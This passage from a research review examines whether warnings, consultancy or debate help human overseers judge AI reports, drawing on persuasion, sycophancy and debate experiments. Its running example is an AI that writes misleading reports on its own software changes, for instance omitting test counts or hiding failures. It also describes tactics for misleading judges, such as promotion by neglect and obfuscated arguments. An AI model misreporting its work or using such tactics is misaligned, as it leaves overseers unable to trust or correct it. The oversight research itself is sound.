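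The reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood may be important. Guo and colleagues also tested the briefing on language models that acted as evaluators. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received the information about strategies without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and its ratings of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false claims lower than it had without any briefing. The experiment with people did not detect the same harm from leaving the reminder out, but a warning for overseers could include it without a downside.

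A harder problem is that a misleading test report may use none of the strategies in such a briefing. "97% of tests passed" doesn't appeal to fear or hint at a conspiracy. An inoculation for overseers would need examples of the ways AI reports mislead, such as leaving out the number of tests, describing only trivial failures or reporting the best of several runs. Those examples would have to come from reports whose quality was already known.

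Learning the signs of a misleading report helps an overseer only if sound reports rarely show them. Suppose she learns to reject any report that omits the number of tests. If 60% of misleading reports and 20% of sound ones omit it, she accepts 40% of the misleading reports and 80% of the sound ones, and her d′ is 1.09. If half of the sound reports also omit it, her d′ falls to 0.25, however well she has learned the rule.

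## Experiments that warn people about an AI's influence

The inoculation games and videos mostly teach people to recognise misleading news. In 2025 and 2026 researchers also began warning people about the AI system they were about to talk to. These warnings are much closer to the line above the test report, but their results conflict. One short warning roughly halved an AI's effect on political attitudes. Others made people trust a chatbot less, or showed them exactly which products it was promoting, but hardly changed their decisions.

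### How persuasive an AI can be

The more persuasive an AI is, the more a warning has to counteract. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

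The researchers attribute this advantage to how much information the AI supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. However, slower messages also gave people more time to think of objections, so the drop in information may not be the only reason the lead disappeared.

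Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. An overseer who reads a long, dense report on a software change may have the same difficulty telling which claims are accurate.

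When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is somewhat reassuring in politics, where people may have months before they vote, but an overseer usually decides as soon as she has read the report.

Influence outside such experiments can also be much weaker. In a field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

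Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. But an overseer's job requires her to read the AI's case for its own work, so the larger figure probably better reflects her situation. The smaller figure may better reflect what she absorbs from using the same system every day for other things.

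People also seem to resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to a chatbot. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded as a result. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

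In the older forewarning experiments, people resisted persuasion mainly by arguing back. A notice that only identifies the author as an AI might weaken an overseer's resistance, if she didn't already know, by making her less inclined to argue. She still needs to think of the objections she would have raised with a colleague, even though she doesn't need to persuade the AI.

### Warnings that reduced persuasion

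Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found the largest benefit. Their warning, only a few sentences long, said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and that they may select information to emphasise one side. Apart from its length, the warning would almost suit the test report.

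In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's starting opinion, or in a randomly chosen direction if that opinion was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%).

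In absolute terms, the benefit was small. The general warning reduced the AI's influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by 3.2 in the second, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for. For them, the warning reduced the AI's influence by 3.5 points, which was not detectably better than the general warning alone. People could probably tell which side the AI was arguing for once it started, so learning this beforehand gave them little new information.

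After reading about manipulation, participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds. One of the five housing questions gave them a reason to answer sincerely, because it asked them to choose which of two organisations should receive a real donation. But the published result averages that choice with four opinion ratings.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more hostile warning. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of them first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT, which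 had been instructed to remain truthful, then tried to change one of the participant's mistaken beliefs in a three-round conversation.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). Another group read that the model had biases in no particular political direction, which AI companies try to correct. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this notice did.

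Orchinik and Rand found no benefit from naming a direction, possibly because their warning named something different. They told people which conclusion the AI would argue for, while DiGiuseppe and Robison told them it was biased towards their political opponents. The warnings that named no direction also differed. DiGiuseppe and Robison's described a flaw that companies were trying to fix, while Orchinik and Rand's described an AI that might be trying to manipulate the reader. People may resist an opponent or a manipulator more than they resist a source that makes honest mistakes.

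In the conversations, people who had read the stronger partisan warning resisted by writing more and arguing more, and didn't simply dismiss what the AI wrote. Arguing back may work less well in longer exchanges. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a language model to check its recommendation. The model defended its original answer more strongly as they challenged it harder. If persuasion depends on the number of claims a person reads, an overseer who argues with the AI that wrote the report will have more of its claims to resist.

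### Warnings that changed trust more than decisions

An AI can also mislead people by agreeing with them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

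Some participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the conversation. The first stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added both that sentence and a statement that such validation can harm relationships and well-being. The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Participants presumably already knew that they were talking to an AI.

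Both fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they didn't reliably make people less convinced they had been in the right (d = −0.08 and −0.09), or more willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (d = 0.06 and −0.01). Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give a false sense of protection.

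The gap between trust and influence may be smaller than it looks, though, because the effects on trust were also small and the intervals around the two sets of results overlap. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest. Three of the four intervals for the fuller warnings' effects on people's judgments and intentions extended past that point in the helpful direction. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

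Warnings also had little effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote those books, the figure rose to 61.2%. Another group faced the same sales effort but knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, a drop of 5.7 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

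The warned group did recognise the promotion more often. After choosing, participants could name the products they thought the chatbot had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of those products that really were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% without labels and 35.1% with them. Even the higher score is low, since the labels had identified the sponsored products throughout. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's advice.

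The chatbot's methods help to explain why the labels were so weak. It added caveats and warnings to its descriptions of unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to those of sponsored books, and it was also much more likely to describe the unsponsored books flatly and briefly. These two habits predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did. The researchers didn't assign the habits at random, so the habits may not have caused the choices. If they did, the labels were on the wrong books, because a shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label has a reason to discount the praise beside it but no reason to look again at a book that the chatbot dismissed in a sentence.

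Something similar can happen when an AI proposes one of two fixes for a software fault. An overseer who reads that the AI may favour its own proposal can discount its praise for that fix. But if the AI's report mentions the other fix only briefly, with two caveats, she may still never seriously consider it.

### Why the results differ

| What the AI did | Participants | Effect of the warning on its influence | Effect on how people saw the AI | Was there a correct answer? |
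|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued against people's political views | 3,208 | Reduced by 48% | No significant change in trust in AI generally | No |
| Argued against mistaken economic beliefs | 2,144 | Reduced by 28% (stronger partisan warning) | Trust in AI fell | Yes, if economists' consensus is right |
| Agreed with people about their own conflicts | 2,610 | No reliable reduction | Trust and perceived objectivity fell | No |
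| Promoted sponsored books | 2,012 | From 61.2% to 55.5%, not significant | Recognition of promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1% | Only for which books were promoted |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured influence. Orchinik and Rand reported a percentage of the change in people's attitudes, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared people's final answers in standard deviations. If political attitudes in Orchinik and Rand's study had a standard deviation of 25 points, the general warning's effects of 1.8 and 3.2 points would be 0.07 and 0.13 standard deviations. These are similar to the 0.08 and 0.09 by which the fuller labels reduced people's belief that they were in the right. Orchinik and Rand could detect such small effects more easily because they had also measured attitudes before the conversation.

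Ibrahim and colleagues also didn't include a chatbot that didn't flatter people, so their experiment doesn't show how much influence there was to remove, or whether a reduction of 0.08 was a large or small share of it. The labels may have worked roughly as well as the political warning, and the contrast between "48%" and "no reliable effect" may be due more to the measurements than to the warnings.

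This can't explain the shopping result. Persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points over neutral descriptions, and the warning reduced that effect by 5.7 points, or about 17%. The published standard errors give a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 12.5 points for the reduction. At the top of that interval, the warning would have removed about 36% of the influence, slightly less than the bottom of the range for political attitudes. The unwarned shoppers took part in January and the warned ones in February, which weakens the comparison because the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at the same time.

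People's prior opinions explain more of the pattern. In both studies where warnings clearly worked, the AI argued against something people already believed. They could resist by keeping their view, and they already had reasons for it. In the study of personal conflicts, the AI supported the view people were inclined to take of themselves, so resisting it meant arguing against their own side. The book buyers had no settled view to return to, and probably knew little about most of the books beyond what the chatbot told them.

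Subject matter explains the pattern less well. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. The topic was political, as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, but the AI agreed with people instead of opposing them.

An overseer usually resembles the book buyer, because she has no opinion about a software change before she reads the report on it. If she has been pleased with the system's earlier work, she is more like the person whom the chatbot flatters, since a favourable report confirms what she expects. She resembles the political participants only if she already opposes the change before she reads the report, and then she needs the least protection from a report that recommends it.

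Alternatively, warnings may work against only some kinds of influence. A warning gives people a reason to look for weak points in an argument about housing policy, which they can then rebut. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and none of the labels reduced that feeling. Promotion by neglect gives people no argument to rebut. This explanation fits the studies about as well as the one based on prior opinions. The studies can't distinguish the two because each tested one kind of influence on people with one starting position. A future experiment could do so by having an AI argue openly, with and without a warning, to people who have no opinion on the subject.

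Trust is a poor guide to whether a warning has worked. Ibrahim and colleagues found that trust fell without a reliable change in influence, while Orchinik and Rand found the reverse. These findings aren't exact opposites, because the first study measured trust in a particular chatbot and the second measured trust in generative AI as a whole. Still, a company that tested its warning by asking overseers how much they trusted the system could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the warning's effect on their verdicts.

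### Whether warned people judged better

Reducing an AI's influence helps only when the AI is misleading. Most of these experiments can't show whether warned people judged better, because political attitudes, personal conflicts and the choice of a book have no agreed correct answer.

The economic beliefs come closest to having a correct answer, and there the warning did harm. Without it, 34.4% of people gave up the mistaken belief entirely or accepted the economists' position. After the stronger partisan warning, only 22.1% did, so about 12 in every hundred people kept an error that a truthful AI would otherwise have corrected. This warning was unusually slanted, since people in the two parties received opposite versions of the same accusation. A fairer one might have done less damage, but people who argue back because they distrust a source will also do so when it is right.

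In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that true claims had no consistent persuasive advantage over false ones. Such an advantage would make warnings more useful. In the study, 3,996 Americans talked with AI systems about conspiracy theories they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the systems to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed them to lie. The systems could substantially raise or lower belief, and people rated the AI as more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one.

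Suppose, then, that an AI argues for the right answer in a proportion p of cases, and moves people's judgments by m points towards whatever it argues for. On average it moves them towards the truth by

pm − (1 − p)m = (2p − 1)m.

If a warning halves the AI's influence in every case, it also halves this average. With m = 10 and an AI that is right 80% of the time, people gain 6 points without the warning and 3 with it. If the AI is right 20% of the time, they lose 6 points without the warning and 3 with it. A warning that works equally well against true and false arguments therefore helps only when the AI is wrong more often than it is right, and few developers would keep using such a system. To help with a mostly reliable system, a warning has to weaken false arguments considerably more than true ones. Orchinik and Rand list this as a problem for future work.

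In a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce people's over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

People can learn to distinguish reliable AI systems from unreliable ones if they find out whether the AI was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students got only 47% right. Participants answered all 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how much participants relied on it in the fifth.

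When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they followed a previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and a previously unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Participants who got no feedback apparently hadn't noticed that the unhelpful assistant was wrong in all four of their discussions with it.

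The consent form in the first experiment gave these participants a warning of sorts by stating that the study involved some deception. The second experiment followed the same procedure without the feedback. Since everyone read the form, there is no unwarned group to compare them with, but the warning clearly wasn't enough to make them distrust the worse assistant.

Feedback taught people which assistant to trust, but an overseer also needs to notice when a trusted assistant is wrong. In the first experiment, assistants with a perfect record were just as persuasive when they then argued for a false answer. They moved people's confidence towards the false answer by 46 points on average, compared with 45 points for true and false answers together. Only 24 people faced a false claim from such an assistant. In one published conversation, an assistant that had been right four times in a row talked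 a participant out of the correct answer on the fifth.

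## Human judges in consultancy and debate experiments

An overseer who never finds out whether an AI was right has to judge each answer on its merits. Experiments on consultancy and debate test how well people do this, using questions to which the researchers know the correct answers. In some experiments, the judges know in advance that the AI will sometimes be wrong. Judges with this knowledge have still not been good at spotting the wrong answers. Adding a second AI to argue the opposite case seems to help more than a warning, though nobody has compared the two directly.

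### Why stronger consultants misled judges

In 2024, a year after Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy, Akbir Khan and colleagues compared the two protocols with language models as the advisers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) that Khan's human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on difficult reading questions with debate. Consultancy worked less well, and Recchia and colleagues report that judges in Khan's study agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate.

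It may seem odd that a better adviser produces worse verdicts. But these consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. If a judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share w of the wrong ones, her accuracy is

½a + ½(1 − w) = ½ + ½(a − w).

Accuracy therefore depends only on the gap between a and w. If a more persuasive consultant raises a from 80% to 85% and w from 50% to 65%, the judge's accuracy falls from 65% to 60%. She already accepted most of the correct answers, so the consultant's extra skill mainly leads her to accept more wrong ones.

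Both experiments hid the story from the judge, so a debater could help simply by quoting it. When judges can see everything that the debaters can, debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to a review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

Questioning the adviser may also help less than it appeared to. In 2022, Bowman and his colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and participants who asked the model nothing were the most accurate. Harder questions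 may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people who answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

### Judges who knew that the model was sometimes wrong

Recchia and colleagues gave the clearest warning in this group of experiments. They told every participant that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

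In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. After giving a first answer, they questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and then answered again. The researchers taught them ways to expose errors, such as asking for specific facts first and presenting each option separately as a true-or-false question. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right about exactly three of each person's four.

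Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. They would have scored 75% if they had always accepted the model's direct answer.

Recchia and colleagues found that when the model's answer was wrong, participants were still right in 72 of 192 cases (38%). The overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. So for every 100 answers, these judges caught about 9 of the 25 wrong ones and rejected about 13 of the 75 right ones. If these rates stayed the same, the model would have to be right less than about 68% of the time for the judges to do better than someone who always deferred to it.

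People detected an error in only some of the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, had made a slip, already knew the answer or had broken the rules by looking it up. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all 192 cases, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. These participants had both a warning and some instruction in how to use it.

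Half the participants also read two short arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each option, in a small debate without rebuttals. These participants were more accurate than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong, and the researchers found no matching drop in accuracy when it was right. But the difference in overall accuracy (73% against 69%) was not statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the comparison for wrong answers in advance.

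The arguments may have worked partly by making people trust the model less in general. People who read them moved less towards the model's answer, but the researchers did not detect a larger effect when that answer was wrong. These readers' stated probabilities were also slightly less accurate, because the model was usually right and the other group trusted it more.

### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

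Those participants had only a few minutes for each question and no outside sources. In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more time and let them search online. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants first read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and the same statement about its reliability. Half of them also received a list of things to check, which GPT-4 had written.

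The group without the list was right 74% of the time, and the group with it was right 73% of the time. People given more time, better pay, internet access and a warning were right about as often as they would have been if they had believed everything the model wrote.

Their research also made them more confident in the model's wrong answers, though less so than in its correct ones. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model's answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

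Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. But some increase is reasonable even for someone without that bias. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If a judge starts at 75% and finds no contradiction, she should move to

(0.75 × 0.95) ÷ (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 83%.

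A judge who checks a wrong answer for contradictions and misses them will be more confident in that answer. This is a mistake if she treats a poor search as a thorough one. A judge who does not understand the law of evidence may find contradictions for very few wrong answers, so finding none should hardly change her mind.

The warning itself gave people a reason to defer to the model. One participant could not settle a legal question and leaned towards the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". That is a fair reading of what the researchers had said. Someone who knows that an adviser is right 75% of the time, and has no other evidence about a particular answer, should accept it. The warning can change her verdict only if she finds some sign that this answer is wrong.

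The model's list of things to check was a poor guide. Legal, medical and language experts examined the lists for the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong. They thought that only 39% of the suggestions, and 55% of those the model had marked as high priority, would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Participants who had the list moved towards wrong answers as much as those who didn't, but less towards right ones.

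### Debates about disputed claims

Consultants in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues were much less reliable. The researchers recruited 68 American judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who doubted vaccines and masks. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. In consultancy, the researchers assigned GPT-4o to argue either that a claim was true or that it was false, and the assigned side was correct about half the time. GPT-4o's instructions described winning as more important than "absolute honesty".

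The judges read guidelines before they began. Rahman and colleagues describe these as covering how to engage with the AI and interpret its arguments, but their description doesn't mention the consultant's honesty, so it is not safe to assume the judges were warned.

Accuracy fell slightly over the 448 consultancy sessions, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published results can also be split by whether the consultant was right. The table compares them with the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

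| Experiment | Judges' accuracy when the AI was right | Judges' accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Accuracy from always agreeing with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 38% | 71% | 75% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 84% | 37% | 60% | 49% |

Before they heard the consultant, Rahman's judges were right about 61% of the time, whether it was going to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. A consultant arguing for the correct answer raised their accuracy by about 22 points, and one arguing for the incorrect answer lowered it by about 24. The judges' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′) rose only from about 0.6 to 0.7, while they became much more willing to agree with the consultant.

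Correct consultants were somewhat more persuasive. They persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while incorrect consultants persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. But more judges had started out right, so incorrect consultants had more people to mislead. Judges may also have been less sure of their initially wrong answers, which would have made them easier to correct.

With debate, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and judges ended up 10 points more accurate than after consultancy. Most of the advantage came from judges with mainstream views, who were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among the sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from abandoning correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates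 and 22.9% of consultancies.

Some of this advantage may come from the judges rather than the protocol. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group with more practice. Their initial answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancy sessions, but careful people may gain more from hearing an argument.

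### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person only one protocol. Their 507 participants considered pairs of statements about developments most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned such flights, constraining an existing market. The false one was that it had funded research and then concluded the idea wasn't viable. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played the debaters and the consultant.

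In the best-known result, 92 of these participants read a debate, and their accuracy on the question being debated rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 going from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than in the debate group.

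The debate group's 16-point gain is probably inflated, because the group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final score of 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. Two other groups also read a debate on their question before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, 324 people went from 48% correct to 59%. That final score is clearly better than guessing, and a gain of about 10 points is a safer estimate than 16.

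Participants first stated a general belief about the subject, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. In the group of 92, those whose general belief was wrong improved from 20% to 44% accuracy on the specific question after reading the debate, so most of them still chose the false statement.

Majority voting improved accuracy more than discussion did. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took each group's majority answer, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Discussing the debate added almost nothing to the accuracy people had gained by reading it.

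### The comparison nobody has made

None of these results measures the effect of a warning. Recchia and colleagues warned all their judges, so they had no unwarned group for comparison. The other experiments compared consultancy with debate, which differ in several ways. Debate gives the judge a second set of arguments and more facts. In Carro's experiment, the consultancy judges also chatted with the consultant, while the debate judges read a finished exchange.

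Debate also includes an implicit warning. Carro and colleagues told readers in an introduction that each debater would argue for a different statement. Since the statements conflicted, readers could work out that one debater had to be defending a falsehood. A person in consultancy can't work this out from the format, so some of debate's advantage could come from greater suspicion of each speaker.

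No published consultancy or debate experiment appears to have randomly warned some human judges and not others. In the two rows of the table, judges with an explicit warning caught 38% of the AI's errors and judges without a reported one caught 37%. These similar rates don't show whether the warning had an effect, because the questions, the models and the people also differed.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to consultancy or debate, and within each protocol to a warning or a neutral notice, then report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. They would need about 380 judgments of wrong answers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 37% to 47% in the errors caught. The freelancers in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues made 1,272 such judgments. Repeated judgments by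 the same person provide less information than independent ones, but an experiment of about that size could detect a large benefit.

### What an opponent adds to a warning

The supersonic debate shows that an opponent can give a judge specific facts that a warning does not. One debater argued that the United States could not have banned something that didn't functionally exist. The argument is good if the premise is true, and a reader who had been told to be careful might have found nothing wrong with it. The other debater pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976, a fact that contradicted the premise and that the reader could have looked up.

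A warning above the summary in the AI's report on its software change would alert the overseer that something may be missing. An opponent with access to the logs could tell her what is missing, for example that the AI had run twenty test suites and reported three, or that one of the 12 failures destroys saved files. She needs the total number of suites to interpret the three favourable results, and she could check the opponent's claim by opening a single file.

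Rahman and colleagues found some evidence that debaters do this. They had two AI models classify the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Debaters presented conflicting evidence in about 67% of cases, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. Debaters also pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies more often, though in under 10% of cases.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the mechanism more clearly, using AI judges. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five combinations of models, the judge did significantly better with the critic than in consultancy.

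In those three combinations, the gain came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Judges thus became better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, which the warnings in earlier experiments rarely achieved. Elasky and colleagues attribute this improvement to critics' concrete reasons for disagreeing, such as an input on which the code would fail.

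The other two combinations showed no benefit. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the work much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and human judges may behave differently. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, and debate gave most of them no comparable benefit. Still, the result suggests that an overseer should check an AI's objection rather than merely weigh one AI's word against another's.

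Checking matters even more in a debate with assigned sides, because the opponent has to object to sound work as well as faulty work. Like a warning printed above every report, the presence of an objection gives judges no information about whether the work is sound, so only the objection's content can help them.

The overseer in the earlier example approves 45 of 50 sound changes and 30 of 50 faulty ones, so 65 of her 100 verdicts are correct. Suppose an opponent names a real flaw in 18 of those 30 faulty changes and she confirms each flaw, but the opponent also misleads her into rejecting two sound changes. She now approves 43 sound changes and 12 faulty ones, and 81 of her verdicts are correct. If she can't check the objections and simply becomes stricter, she is in the same position as an overseer who was only warned.

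An opponent can also lower a judge's overall accuracy when the first AI is highly reliable. If the opponent raises her accuracy by 20 points on the first AI's wrong answers and lowers it by 2 points on the right ones, her overall accuracy rises when that AI is right 75% of the time but falls slightly when it is right 95% of the time. Recchia and colleagues detected no such loss among their human judges, but they cite an earlier study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which AI judges did show one.

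### When the opponent cannot point to the flaw

Debate requires true arguments to persuade judges better than false ones. In 2019, Irving and Askell were concerned that human biases might prevent this, and they argued that researchers should test it with people before relying on debate. The evidence since then is mixed. Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which each participant heard a single adviser, arguing for the truth helped only when the participant was already very confident in an answer. People are rarely that confident about work they could not have done themselves.

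Adding an opponent doesn't remove presentation effects either. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, judges were right much more often when the truthful side spoke first. Carro and colleagues had the debaters write simultaneously and presented each debate in both orders. This balances any effect of order across many judges, but each judge still reads the arguments in one order.

A more basic problem arises when the opponent knows that a conclusion is wrong but can't find the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. It affects *recursive debate*, in which a debater breaks a large claim into smaller ones and the two sides argue about one of them. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, a dishonest debater can break an easy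 question into subclaims so hard that the opponent can't locate the flaw. The problem arose in Barnes's experiments even though no one had designed the debates to produce it.

Suppose an AI argues that its software change is safe because 100 statements about different parts of the program are all true. One is false, but the AI's opponent can't tell which. If the judge has time to examine only one statement, the opponent has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. The other 99% of the time, the judge finds that the challenged statement is true and concludes that the opponent was objecting just to object.

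A judge with no bias may still reach the wrong verdict here. Warning her that the argument may hide a flaw doesn't help, because the opponent has already told her that it does. If she distrusts every long argument, she will also reject sound ones, since a true explanation of a large program may need 100 statements too.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors propose *prover-estimator debate* as a remedy. The prover, Alice, still breaks the claim into subclaims, but her opponent, the estimator Bob, now assigns each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a subclaim, state whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and debate that subclaim further.

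In the software example, Bob could give each of the 100 statements a 99% chance of being true, which is a fair estimate for any one of them if he can't tell them apart. But if he treats them as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. His estimates therefore count against the conclusion even though he hasn't found the error. To defend the conclusion, Alice has to show that he is wrong about a particular statement, and if she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she has no good reason to pick one over another.

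The proposal is a theoretical result about debate protocols, and it has its own limitations. It also does not remove people from the process. If a human judge decides the last subclaim, the two debaters still choose its wording.

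## When the AI is optimised against the overseer

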